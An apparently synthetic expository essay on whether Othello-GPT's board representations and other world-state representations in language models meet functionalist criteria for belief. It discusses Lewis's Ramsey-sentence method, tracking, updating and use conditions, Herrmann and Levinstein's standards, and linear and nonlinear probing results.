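# Board-State and World-State Representations in Language Models as Candidates for Belief

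## Belief as a functional role and the models in which it is sought

A board-state representation is a pattern of activity inside a neural network from which an observer can read the current position in a board game. A world-state representation does the same for any other situation, such as which object is in which box in a short story. Researchers have found that networks trained only to predict the next move in a list of moves or the next word in a text can develop such patterns without anyone building them in. The patterns change as the input changes, and when researchers edit them mid-computation, the network's predictions can change to match the edited state.

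On functionalist views in the philosophy of mind, a belief is any internal state that is shaped by evidence and guides action. If those views are right, a language model's internal record of an Othello board is a candidate for belief, and experiments can help decide whether it is one.

### Functionalism about belief

According to functionalism, a state counts as a pain, a desire or a belief because of the role it plays in a larger system, regardless of what the system is made of. This role consists of causal relations to sensory stimulation, behaviour and other mental states, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004). Block (1996), in *What is Functionalism?*, compares mental terms with the word "carburettor". Anything that mixes fuel and air in an internal combustion engine is a carburettor, whatever it is made of.

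The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) lists four causes and effects of belief that recur in the literature. Thinking over premises that one accepts typically causes belief in what plainly follows from them. Looking at a red shirt in good light typically causes the belief that the shirt is red. Believing that an action would bring about something one wants typically causes an intention to act, and believing something typically leads one to assert it when there is reason to be sincere. The whole pattern is the *belief role*. It consists of the *evidential role*, which covers how beliefs arise and change, and the *action-guiding role*, which covers what they lead to.

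Functionalism arose partly from problems with logical behaviourism, an earlier theory on which talk about the mind is really talk about dispositions to behave. Someone who believes it is about to rain may still leave their umbrella at home because they enjoy being in the rain. How a person acts on a belief depends on what they want, and wanting is also a mental state. A definition of belief in terms of behaviour therefore has to mention desire, and vice versa. The philosopher David Lewis showed how to define both without circularity.

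### The Ramsey–Lewis method

*Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis, 1972) begins with a detective telling guests at a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body. Among other things, the detective says that X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room. The guests have never heard the names X, Y and Z, but they follow the story because it gives each name a role. If they then learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people, they must conclude that X is Plum.

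Lewis proposed that the names of mental states get their meaning in the same way, with common-sense psychology as the story. To define them, we collect the platitudes that everyone knows about how stimuli, mental states and behaviour cause one another, join them into one long sentence, replace each mental term with its own variable, and put "there exist" in front. The result is called a Ramsey sentence, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. It contains no mental words, and a belief is whatever fills the place where the word "belief" stood.

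A theory with only two platitudes is enough to show the method at work:

1. Rain falling before a person's open eyes typically causes the person to believe that it is raining.
2. Believing that it is raining, together with wanting to stay dry, typically causes the person to pick up an umbrella.

Write *x* for the believing and *y* for the wanting. The Ramsey sentence is:

> ∃*x* ∃*y* [rain before the eyes typically causes *x*, and *x* together with *y* typically causes picking up an umbrella]

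A person S believes that it is raining if and only if:

> ∃*x* ∃*y* [rain before the eyes typically causes *x*, and *x* together with *y* typically causes picking up an umbrella, and S is in *x*]

The definition of "S wants to stay dry" is the same except that its last clause is "S is in *y*". Neither definition uses one mental word to explain another, so they are no longer circular. But *x* counts as a belief partly because of its effect when combined with *y*, and *y* is described here only by its effect when combined with *x*. Anyone looking for a belief in a machine therefore also has to look for something that plays the role of desire.

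The toy theory is too weak to define anything real. A wish to lend a friend an umbrella would fit the place of *y* as well as a wish to stay dry. Adding platitudes rules out some of these alternatives, which is why Lewis wanted all of them. Lewis also required at first that only one set of states fit the theory. If two sets fitted equally well, the mental terms would name nothing, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two. *Reduction of Mind* (1994), published two decades later, leans towards calling such terms ambiguous. By then Lewis had also given up the idea that one can simply gather the platitudes. Common-sense psychology is tacit, like a speaker's knowledge of grammar. People can tell which explanations conform to it, but they cannot write out its principles.

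For Lewis, a state may deserve the name "belief" if it fills the belief role well enough, even if imperfectly. For example, a detective who tells the guests that Y was in the attic at 11:17, when the true time was 11:37, has still told them about Y. Lewis held that ordinary usage does not settle exactly how well a state must fill the role, and much of the disagreement about belief in neural networks is over this question.

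Real beliefs also differ from the toy example because there is no obvious limit to the propositions a person could believe. Block points out that the belief that John loves Mary is systematically connected to the belief that Mary loves John, and a list of separate states would miss this connection. Lewis therefore treated belief as a single relation between people and propositions, much as temperature in centigrade relates objects to numbers. The platitudes then describe believing that *p*, for any *p*.

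Another question is whether beliefs come in separate pieces. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis takes up Ramsey's description of belief as a map by which we steer. If a map shows one suburb east of another, no piece torn from it will show only that fact, because any piece that shows it will also show something of the suburbs' shapes and sizes. An Othello board is unusual among maps because it can be cut into 64 squares that each carry a separate fact.

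### Roles and occupants

A role is distinct from its *occupant*, the state that in fact plays it. Lewis illustrated the distinction with a bicycle combination lock in *An Argument for the Identity Theory* (1966). Such a lock is unlocked when it is in the state that setting the combination typically causes, and that typically causes the lock to open when gently pulled. Anyone who understands the word "unlocked" knows this. Someone who takes the lock apart may also discover that setting the combination lines up the slots in a row of discs, and that the lock opens when they line up. In these locks, being unlocked is the alignment of the slots. In a lock of another design, a different state could play the same role.

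The argument about minds has the same form. Mental state M is, by definition, whatever occupies a certain causal role. Scientists discover that physical state P occupies that role, so M is P. Lewis thought that the occupant in human beings was some pattern of neural activity, but the definition also allows for currents on a silicon chip or even a huge collection of jangling beer cans. Functionalists disagree about whether "belief" names the occupant, as Lewis held, or the more abstract property of having some state that occupies the role. On either view, someone has to look inside the system to find out what occupies the role.

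Without some restriction, almost anything would occupy almost any functional role. Block imagines a simple machine that announces whether it has received an odd or an even number of 1s, and a person who shouts "one" at a bucket of water twice. Afterwards, one can pair the bucket's first physical condition with the machine's first state and its second condition with the second state, and declare that the bucket was counting. But the bucket lacks the right behaviour in cases that did not happen. If the input had been different, a real counter would have gone into a different state and given a different answer. The same requirement applies to a neural network, and researchers can test this by supplying the other input, or imposing the other state, and observing what the network does.

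Some philosophers reject this approach. Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett hold that a system has beliefs if attributing them captures the pattern in its behaviour, whatever its internal workings, and eliminativists deny that there are any beliefs. The older literature counted chess computers as believers only on theories that require little internal structure. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the internal representations of large language models may be complex enough to satisfy more demanding theories.

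### Inside a next-token predictor

Most of the networks studied are transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in a game, moves. At each point in the sequence, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that govern its computation, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Training repeats this over an enormous number of sequences.

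Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) applied this procedure to the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. Their network, Othello-GPT, treats each game as a sentence in a language of 60 words, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. It receives no picture of the board and no rules. It would have to use the order of moves to work out even that square C4 is directly below B4.

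Inside the network, each token becomes a list of numbers, 512 of them in Othello-GPT. The list passes through a stack of layers, eight in this case. Each layer reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back in:

> new list = old list + what the layer computed

This running total, kept separately for each position in the sequence, is the *residual stream*. An *activation* is the list of numbers at one layer and one position. An Alignment Forum post, *Gears-Level Mental Models of Transformer Interpretability*, describes the stream as a communication channel through which later layers can read whatever earlier layers add. After the last layer, a final step converts the list at the latest position into a score for every possible next token.

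*Attention* passes information between positions. At each position, an attention component gives weights to that position and every earlier one. The weights add up to one, and the component combines information from these positions in proportion to their weights. A mask blocks later positions so that the network cannot use the answer to make its prediction. The rest of the layer works on each position separately, so any information about the first nineteen moves in the activation at the twentieth came through attention.

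One could write this entire computation as a single huge formula, but Millière and Buckner (2024) argue in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* that such a formula would be useless for explaining why the network behaves as it does in a given case. Researchers need other tools to find out whether something in the stream stands for the board.

### Probes and interventions

A *probe* is a separate, usually small, classifier that researchers train to read a fact from a network's activations. To build one for square E4, they run the network on many games and save the activation after each move. They pair each activation with the true condition of E4, which is black, white or empty. They fit the probe on most of the pairs and test it on the rest. A *linear* probe scores each of the three conditions with a weighted sum of the activation's 512 numbers and picks the condition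 with the highest score. A nonlinear probe adds a step of computation between the numbers and the scores. It can recover information encoded in a more complex way, but the more powerful the probe, the harder it is to tell how much of the computation the network had already done.

High probe accuracy shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but we wouldn't conclude that the pond represents the word.

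An *intervention* tests whether the network uses the information that a probe detects. The idea comes from a theory of causation in which X causes Y if changing X, while holding everything else fixed, would change Y. Researchers stop the network partway through its computation, edit an activation so that the probe's output for E4 changes from a black disc to a white one, and let the computation continue. Then they compare the network's new predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

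Kenneth Li explained probing and intervention with a parable in *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (The Gradient, 2023). Two friends play Othello indoors and call out their moves. A crow outside the window, which cannot see the board, starts calling out moves too, nearly all of them legal. One day the host finds two kinds of birdseed on the windowsill, laid out in a grid that matches the current position. Finding the seeds corresponds to a successful probe. The guest then rearranges them while the crow is distracted, and the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement, which corresponds to a successful intervention.

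### Othello

Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Li and colleagues label the rows with letters from top to bottom and the columns with numbers. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4, and black moves first. Every move must trap at least one opposing disc in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the mover's own, and every trapped disc flips to the mover's colour. Black's four possible openings are therefore C5, D6, E3 and F4. A player without a legal move passes. When neither player can move, the one with more discs wins.

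Because discs flip, a list of moves does not show the board. Suppose a game begins E3, D3, C4. Black's E3 traps the white disc on E4. White's D3 traps the black disc on D4, and Black's C4 traps the same disc, now white, from above.

| Position | C4 | D3 | D4 | D5 | E3 | E4 | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | empty | empty | black | white | empty | white | black |
| After Black plays E3 | empty | empty | black | white | black | black | black |
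| After White plays D3 | empty | white | white | white | black | black | black |
| After Black plays C4 | black | white | black | white | black | black | black |

The disc on D4 has changed colour twice in three moves, although no move in the list names D4. No move can name it, because the four central squares are occupied from the start and the network's vocabulary has no token for them. To know the disc's colour, one has to work through the effects of every move in order.

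A person who knows the rules of Othello can easily work out the board from a list of moves, and a short program can do it for any game. Researchers therefore know the true state of every square after every move, and can check a probe's answers for all 64 squares in each position. They can also edit the state of a square in the network's activations and calculate exactly which moves should then become legal. There are far too many possible games for a network to memorise. Li and colleagues generated 20 million training games from random legal moves, so the games reflected no strategy, and their network learned to make legal moves almost without error. For a language model trained on ordinary text, as The Gradient essay concedes, researchers know at best a small fraction of the world that the text describes.

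## What a state must do to occupy the belief role

### Evidence and action

Ramsey compared belief to a map by which we steer in a note of 1929, published after his death in *Foundations of Mathematics and Other Logical Essays* (1931). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019) attributes the idea that beliefs guide action to the American pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce. For Ramsey, a map can be as detailed as we like but not infinite, because nobody could take in an infinite map and our journey would be over before we needed its remoter parts. "All men are mortal" covers an unlimited number of cases, so Ramsey thought it expressed a rule for forming beliefs of this kind rather than such a belief itself. The rule is to regard any man we meet as mortal.

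The map comparison leaves out how the map came to be drawn. An example in Ramsey's earlier paper "Facts and Propositions" (1927) covers how a belief is formed as well as how it guides action. A chicken stops eating a certain sort of caterpillar after some unpleasant experiences with them, and we might say it believes they are poisonous. The bad experiences belong to the belief's evidential role, and avoiding the caterpillars belongs to its action-guiding role. Ramsey suggested that the belief is about poison because the chicken's behaviour is useful if, and only if, the caterpillars are poisonous.

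Whether an action is useful depends on what the agent wants. Robert Stalnaker (1984), in *Inquiry*, built this into a pair of definitions:

- A person desires that P if they are disposed to do what would tend to make P true, supposing that their beliefs are true.
- A person believes that P if they are disposed to do what would tend to satisfy their desires, whatever those are, supposing that P and their other beliefs are true.

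The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* has an everyday example that we can use to test this definition. Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at a party this evening. We expect Jay to believe that she will be there, and to stay away. Staying away would satisfy Jay's desire in a world where Sally is at the party, so the definition correctly counts Jay as believing that she will be there.

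Suppose Jay goes to the party. Jay may want to avoid Sally and believe she is somewhere else, or may want to see her and believe she will be there. Either pair of belief and desire fits what Jay does. What Jay heard earlier would help us choose between them, but Stalnaker's definition of belief mentions only action. *Inquiry* separately discusses how beliefs change in response to new information. A test for belief in a neural network needs to cover both how a state affects action and how it changes in response to new information.

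### The four conditions

Let *x* be the input a network has received so far, *w*(*x*) the world state that this input describes, and *s*(*x*) some internal state of the network. Let *d* be a decoding rule, such as a trained probe, which assigns a content to each value of *s*. Then *s* can meet up to four conditions:

1. *Tracking condition*: *d*(*s*(*x*)) = *w*(*x*) for nearly every input, including inputs that nobody used to find *d*.
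2. *Updating condition*: when a new item *e* extends the input, *e* changes *s* so that its content becomes what the new evidence calls for.
3. *Use condition*: if researchers set *s* to a value with content *c* and leave the input alone, the output changes to one that fits *c*.
4. *Joint condition*: one and the same *s*, under one and the same *d*, meets the tracking, updating and use conditions.

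The tracking condition says "nearly" because beliefs can be false. In Othello, it is hard to separate from the updating condition. The moves determine the board, so a state that matches the board after every move has also changed as each move requires. The difference appears when evidence is incomplete. Suppose that a key is in one of three boxes, and that someone's degrees of belief are 0.5 for box A, 0.3 for box B and 0.2 for box C. They open box A and find it empty. Under the standard Bayesian rule, called conditionalization, they divide each remaining number by the total that remains:

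> box B: 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6  box C: 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4

Someone can update exactly as the evidence requires and still end up with a false belief. For example, they may think the key is most likely in another box when it is really in box C. Updating also means leaving a state unchanged when new input is irrelevant to it. A remark about the weather should not change anyone's view of where the key is.

A state in a transformer changes when its value differs from one position to the next. If a probe decodes E4 as black from the activation at the twentieth move and as white from the activation at the twenty-first, the network's record of E4 has changed. The earlier activation stays the same, because the attention mask prevents later input from altering it. "The same state" therefore means the same kind of pattern, which the same rule can decode at successive positions.

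*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) illustrates the use condition with an example from grammar. After the words "I ate these", a language model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple". If researchers edit the model's representation of "these" from plural to singular, "apple" should become the likelier word. The edit has to change the output in this specific way. If the model started to predict random words instead, that would show that the edited activation mattered, but not that it represented grammatical number.

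### Why one state must do all of it

Goldstein and Levinstein describe how a probe could find a board in a network that doesn't store one. Suppose the network's activations store only the list of moves. A powerful probe could recover this list, learn the rules of Othello during its own training, and compute the board itself. Given the game E3, D3, C4, it would correctly output a black disc on D4 by computing both of that disc's colour changes. Its outputs would be right in every game and change correctly with every move, so the stored list would pass tests of the tracking and updating conditions.

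The probe, however, would have worked out the board itself, and nothing in the network would depend on the result. If researchers edited the activations until the probe reported a white disc on D4, the network would not necessarily switch to the moves that are legal with a white disc there. A linear probe makes this kind of mistake less likely, since it is hard to work out an Othello board from the moves using only weighted sums. But even a very simple probe could go wrong in another case that Goldstein and Levinstein consider, where the network does represent the board but the probe gets its answers from other information that the network ignores.

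In the opposite failure, a pattern meets the use condition but not the tracking or updating conditions. Suppose researchers find a pattern that, when added to the activations, makes the network predict moves as if E4 held a white disc. In ordinary games this pattern never appears, whatever is on E4. It meets the use condition because adding it changes the predictions in the right way, but it fails the other two because no input ever sets it.

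Both failures could occur in one network. One team might read the board almost perfectly from a state that has no effect on the network's moves, while another steers the moves by editing a different state that ordinary inputs do not set. Together, these findings would not show that any single state occupies the belief role. To test the joint condition, researchers have to edit the same state that the probe reads, and also show that ordinary inputs set it to the values the edits impose. This does not rule out a chain of states. If inputs set a record early in the network and that record sets a later state that steers the output, then inputs do set the later state, and it may meet all the conditions by itself.

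### Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein proposed a related set of tests for large language models. They began with the difficulty of measuring a model's beliefs from outside. Economists can pay people for honest forecasts. For example, someone who announces a probability *x* for an event could receive 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if it happens and 1 − *x*² dollars if it does not. A person who wants money then does best, on average, by announcing their real degree of belief. A language model cannot receive the money and may not want it, but researchers can read and edit every activation in a model, which nobody can do with a brain.

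Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking inside the model for a representation of truth. This would be a tag that marks a sentence as true or false, perhaps with some degree of confidence, and that the model uses to compute its output. The tag could apply to a sentence on any subject, whereas a record of an Othello board covers only 64 squares. They give four criteria for treating such a tag as belief-like.

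*Accuracy* means that the decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. It is the tracking condition applied to sentences. Accuracy matters because true beliefs should help explain the model's success. If the model's tags were often wrong and the errors didn't affect its performance, there would be little point in calling the tags beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the model's evidence. This would have been closer to the updating condition, and to Lewis's view that we should attribute to others the errors we would have made with their evidence and training. They chose accuracy mainly because truth is much easier to test.

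Accuracy alone is not enough, as an earlier experiment by Levinstein and Herrmann showed. They re-examined probes by Azaria and Mitchell that had separated true sentences from false ones with high accuracy. The original sentences included ones like "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations like "Paris is not the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which is roughly chance. The probes had found some property that coincided with truth in the original sentences. Negations are easy to add, but it is harder to rule out other properties, such as being both true and easy to verify online.

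*Coherence* concerns whether the decoded beliefs are consistent with one another. Degrees of belief in a statement and in its negation should add up to one, and "the cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same answer as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Herrmann and Levinstein also ask that the representation be rich. If it covers "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author", it should also cover the two joined by "and". The coherence requirement comes partly from decision theory, where rational degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. It is also practical, because if a model accepted that seven is larger than two but rejected that two is smaller than or equal to seven, we would not know what to say it believed.

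Researchers can test coherence without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a coherent believer's degrees of belief in the two possibilities add up to one. Because coherence doesn't depend on the truth, it is too weak to identify belief. A tag for what is true in some imaginary world would also be coherent. None of the four conditions corresponds to coherence, since each applies to one state at a time.

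*Uniformity* means that the same decoding rule works across topics. If a direction in the activations marked true sentences about cities but false sentences about numbers, researchers would need two rules, and the representation would fail this criterion. Uniformity is closest to the part of the joint condition that fixes *d*. It is meant to let researchers decode beliefs on questions whose answers they do not know. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge weak evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found that the truth direction could differ even between affirmative and negative statements about cities.

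Uniformity is less clearly relevant to whether a state is a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein want a representation that plays a belief-like role in the model and is also useful to the people interpreting it. They describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement. On Lewis's view, a state that occupies the belief role is a belief even if nobody finds a convenient way to read it.

*Use* is nearly the same as the use condition. In one illustration, someone leaving the house in the rain asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence it was using the representation as a belief.

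We can predict the effect of a belief only if we know what goal it serves. A truthful model and a deceptive model would both do better with more true beliefs, but they would use them differently. Herrmann and Levinstein consider this effect easier to test in the case of grammar or an Othello board, where the network's task is clear.

Herrmann and Levinstein treat all four criteria as matters of degree and set no threshold. The better a representation satisfies them, the more helpful it is to think of it as a belief. The tracking, updating and use conditions also come in degrees, since a probe may be right more or less often and an edit may succeed on more or fewer boards. But a high score for tracking in one state cannot be combined with a high score for use in another.

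None of the four criteria requires a representation to update in response to evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein mention conditionalization as the standard account of how beliefs should change, but leave open whether language models must meet any such requirement. They note that philosophers agree more about what beliefs must be like at one time than about how they must change, and that in 2024 researchers had no sophisticated ways to measure changes in a model's beliefs. A functionalist would object that a tag that training had fixed and no prompt could alter might be accurate, coherent, uniform and used, yet lack much of the evidential role of belief.

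### Stricter requirements

Helton (2020) argues in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It* that beliefs must be open to revision. The first premise is that anyone who believes something and has strong enough evidence against it rationally ought to revise the belief. The second is that anyone who ought to revise a mental state is able to, given the psychological mechanisms and skills they already have. A state its owner cannot revise in the face of such evidence is therefore not a belief.

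Helton's main test case is Sheryl, who learns from excellent evidence that the local farmers' market is on Fridays. A small brain lesion later makes her unable to give up this view. When the market moves to Sundays, Sheryl sees the flyers, hears about the change from friends and comes across the market on a Sunday, but she still turns up every Friday to shop. Her view guides her actions and serves as a premise in her reasoning, but Helton denies that it is a belief.

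Many people would say that Sheryl obviously believes it. Helton replies that other mental states can also do much of what her view does. Someone who pretends to be an elephant lets the pretence guide how they walk, and a student who supposes, for the sake of a proof, that some triangle has four sides can draw conclusions from it. These examples show that neither guiding action nor supporting inference is enough on its own for belief, but Sheryl's view does both, and she sincerely asserts it. A follower of Lewis could still say that her view fills the belief role imperfectly but well enough.

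Helton requires the ability to revise a belief in response to evidence, which people do not always use. A juror who dislikes the defendant too much to weigh the evidence fairly still has a belief, because the obstacle is the dislike rather than a missing mechanism. This requirement is weaker than the updating condition, under which the state must actually change when the evidence calls for it.

A different requirement comes from Stich's *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978). Subdoxastic states help to cause beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. One of Stich's examples is the information about grammar that lets us hear at once that a sentence is wrong, even when we cannot state the rule it breaks. Another comes from experiments in which the psychologist Béla Julesz showed a pattern of random dots to each eye. When Julesz shifted part of one pattern sideways, that part seemed to stand in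 front of the rest or behind it. The visual system must have registered the difference between the two patterns, but people could not say why they saw depth.

According to Stich, beliefs differ from subdoxastic states in two ways. We can normally report our beliefs and become conscious of them. Beliefs are also "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. A blog post with the same title as Stich's paper, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes a case in which only the second feature is missing. You consciously judge that a certain principle of syntax holds, and you believe that if it holds, Chomsky is mistaken. But you have no tendency to conclude that he is mistaken, because your representation of the principle is cut off from your other beliefs.

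If Stich is right, a state can meet the joint condition without being a belief. The state that registers the difference between the two dot patterns varies with them, and altering it directly would presumably change the depth the person reports. But it cannot combine in inference with the person's beliefs about other subjects. To pass Stich's test, a network's record of a board or a box would have to be available for many kinds of inference, not only the one prediction the network was trained to make.

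Finally, a belief must combine with desires to guide action. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that this applies even to representationalists such as Jerry Fodor, who hold that a belief is an internal representation with the right causal role. The use condition is weaker because it holds the network's task fixed, such as predicting a legal move, and requires only that editing the state change the output accordingly. To find a state in a machine that would combine with different desires, researchers would have to vary the machine's goals while keeping its record of the world the same.

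### Theories that need no occupant

Interpretationists such as Dennett and Donald Davidson look only at behaviour. As Goldstein and Levinstein present their view, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to promote those goals.

Eric Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* identifies a belief with the cluster of dispositions that we associate with it. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge is disposed to conclude that there is something in the fridge and that there is beer in the house. Nobody could list all the dispositions in the cluster, just as nobody could list everything that a smart person is disposed to think and do. Ramsey's chicken example also fits dispositional theories, despite the map, because Ramsey wrote that the mental side of the chicken's belief would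 consist of parts of its behaviour.

For philosophers who hold that beliefs are made up of dispositions, probing or editing a network's internal states cannot directly settle whether it has beliefs, but it can help explain the network's dispositions. A lasting internal record of the board would give us a reason to expect the network's moves to fit the position in games nobody has tried yet, which a list of its past successes would not. But on their view the record would be a cause of the dispositions that make up the belief, so a network with the same dispositions and no such record would have the same beliefs.

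## Decoding experiments on Othello models

### Legal moves and the first probes

Othello-GPT, the eight-layer network that Li and colleagues trained on 20 million random games, almost always predicts a legal move. They gave it the start of a game that was not in its training data and checked whether the move it rated most probable was legal. The move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for the same network before training. They trained a second network on far less data, from a collection of about 140,000 human championship games, and its error rate was 5.17%.

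To test whether the network achieved such scores by storing games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on 20 million games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This excluded a quarter of all possible games. The new network's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time on sequences it had never received, so stored sequences cannot explain its success. Some boards in the withheld games can also arise from other openings, but the network receives only moves, so it could not use this overlap if it had stored only sequences.

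Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations after each layer. A probe that classified every square as empty would be wrong about 53% of the time. For a tougher comparison, they trained the same kinds of probe on a network with random weights. The table shows the percentage of squares that the probes misclassified.

| Probe and network | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
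|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, random weights | 26.7 | 27.6 | 28.3 | 28.7 | 28.9 |
| Linear, trained network | 21.9 | 20.4 | 21.1 | 22.2 | 23.1 |
| Nonlinear, random weights | 25.5 | 25.5 | 26.0 | 26.2 | 26.4 |
| Nonlinear, trained network | 11.3 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 4.6 |

Probes on the untrained network beat constant guessing because even random weights pass on some information about the moves, so the useful measure is how much training improves on that baseline. Training improved linear probes only a little, and their error rate never fell below 20%. Nonlinear probes were hardly better than linear ones on the untrained network, but after layer 7 of the trained network they got only 1.7% of squares wrong. On the championship network, their best error rate was 9.4%. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, but apparently in a form that no weighted sum can recover.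 The second part of that conclusion was overturned about a year later.

### Mine and theirs

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same trained network with different labels. Their probes classified each square as empty, holding a disc of the player about to move ("mine") or holding a disc of the other player ("theirs"). Linear probes with these labels got up to 99.6% of squares right, compared with about 75% for linear probes with black/white labels. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer network. Their linear probes reached 99.5% in the deeper layers with mine/theirs labels, but stayed at about 75% in every layer with black/white labels.

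The game E3, D3, C4 shows how much the black/white and mine/theirs codings differ. Black's disc on E3 stays black throughout, but its other label goes from "theirs" to "mine" and back to "theirs", because White is to move after E3, Black after D3 and White after C4. The disc on D4 goes from black to white and back to black, but it is "theirs" after all three moves. A disc flipped by a move keeps the label "theirs", and every other disc already on the board changes its label, unless a player has to pass.

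We can see why a linear black/white probe fails on this code. Let *m* be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is theirs, and let *p* be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black exactly when *m* × *p* = 1. A linear probe can only compute a score of the form

> *a* × *m* + *b* × *p* + *c*

and this score would have to be positive for every black disc and negative for every white one. A black disc has *m* and *p* both equal to 1 or both equal to −1. The scores in these two cases add up to 2*c*, so *c* must be positive. A white disc has one of them equal to 1 and the other to −1. These two scores also add up to 2*c*, so *c* must be negative. No choice of weights can satisfy both demands. A nonlinear probe can compute the product, which is probably how Li and colleagues' probes recovered the colours.

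The network encodes the board from the viewpoint of whichever player moves next. Othello-GPT predicts both players' moves, so "mine" switches between Black's discs and White's as the turn changes. As Hazineh and colleagues point out, whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are the mover's and which are the opponent's. With mine/theirs coding, one rule covers both players: a move is legal on an empty square if a line of their discs leads from it to one of mine. With black/white coding, the network would need two versions of this rule and a record of whose turn it is. Consistent with this explanation, both teams found some attention components that draw only on moves by the player about to move, and others that draw only on the opponent's.

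If Othello-GPT has a belief about E3, the belief's content is closer to "the player to move has a disc on E3" than to "E3 is black". Nanda and colleagues take the episode as a warning against projecting our own categories onto a network. They imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity Newton's law uses. Choosing a decoding rule also means choosing which contents to look for, and a poor choice can make a clear representation look obscure.

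### How much of the work the probe does

Goldstein and Levinstein worried that a powerful probe might compute the board itself from a stored list of moves. Some of Li and colleagues' results count against this. Their nonlinear probes failed on the untrained network, although some information about the moves survives there. On the trained network, the probes' errors kept falling until layer 7. We would not expect this if the probes only needed a list of moves, because the first layer could already have gathered one. But larger probes were more accurate, so the probes may have done some of the computation. This worry applies much less to the linear mine/theirs result.

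A high score can also mislead for a more ordinary reason, which is that much of an Othello board is easy to guess. Nanda and colleagues got 61.8% of squares right without looking inside any network, simply by choosing each square's most common state at that point in the game. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turned this kind of comparison into a general method. The *floor* is the accuracy that a classifier can reach from a limited description of the input, with no access to the network. The *ceiling* is the accuracy that the full input allows, which in Othello is 100% because the moves determine the board. Garg calls the gap between them the *headroom* and asks how much of it a probe recovers:

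> share recovered = (probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg built up the floor for Othello in steps. A classifier that received only the move number and the square's position got 62% of squares right. Adding some facts about the latest moves raised this to 66%. When the classifier was also told whether anyone had played on the square, which player it was and how long ago, its accuracy rose to 80% for black/white labels and 81% for mine/theirs. This last set of inputs amounts to the board as it would look if discs never flipped. At that floor, the classifier labels only 65% of occupied squares correctly, and nearly all its mistakes are on those squares. The headroom above the floor therefore measures how far the activations reflect flips. Garg then trained new probes on Othello-GPT and compared their accuracy with this floor.

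| Labels and probe | Floor | Probe accuracy | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black/white, linear | 80% | 74% | −30% |
| Black/white, nonlinear | 80% | 89% | 45% |
| Mine/theirs, linear | 81% | 99% | 92% |

The linear black/white probe was less accurate than a baseline classifier that ignored flips and had no access to the network. Li and colleagues' best linear probe classified 79.6% of squares correctly, which only matched the baseline. These two probes give no reason to think that the network takes account of flips. The linear mine/theirs probe closed 92% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy, which is evidence that the network does take account of them.

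The 45% for the nonlinear probe is probably too low, because Garg trained on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than Li and colleagues used. Their nonlinear probes reached 98.3% accuracy, which would recover more than 90% of the headroom above the same floor. But Garg points out that a classifier that estimated flips by a rule of thumb would set a higher floor, and every probe would then recover a smaller share.

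### Other models and the layout of the board

Most of this evidence comes from one small network with about 25 million parameters. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, with and without pretraining on ordinary text: GPT-2, Bart, T5, Flan-T5, Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on 2,000 random games, between 34% and 77% of the models' top predictions were illegal. After the full set of more than 20 million games, fewer than 0.1% were illegal for every model. Pretraining gave no consistent advantage and often slowed learning. When predicting two moves in a row, even the fully trained models had error rates of 2.8% to 6.2%.

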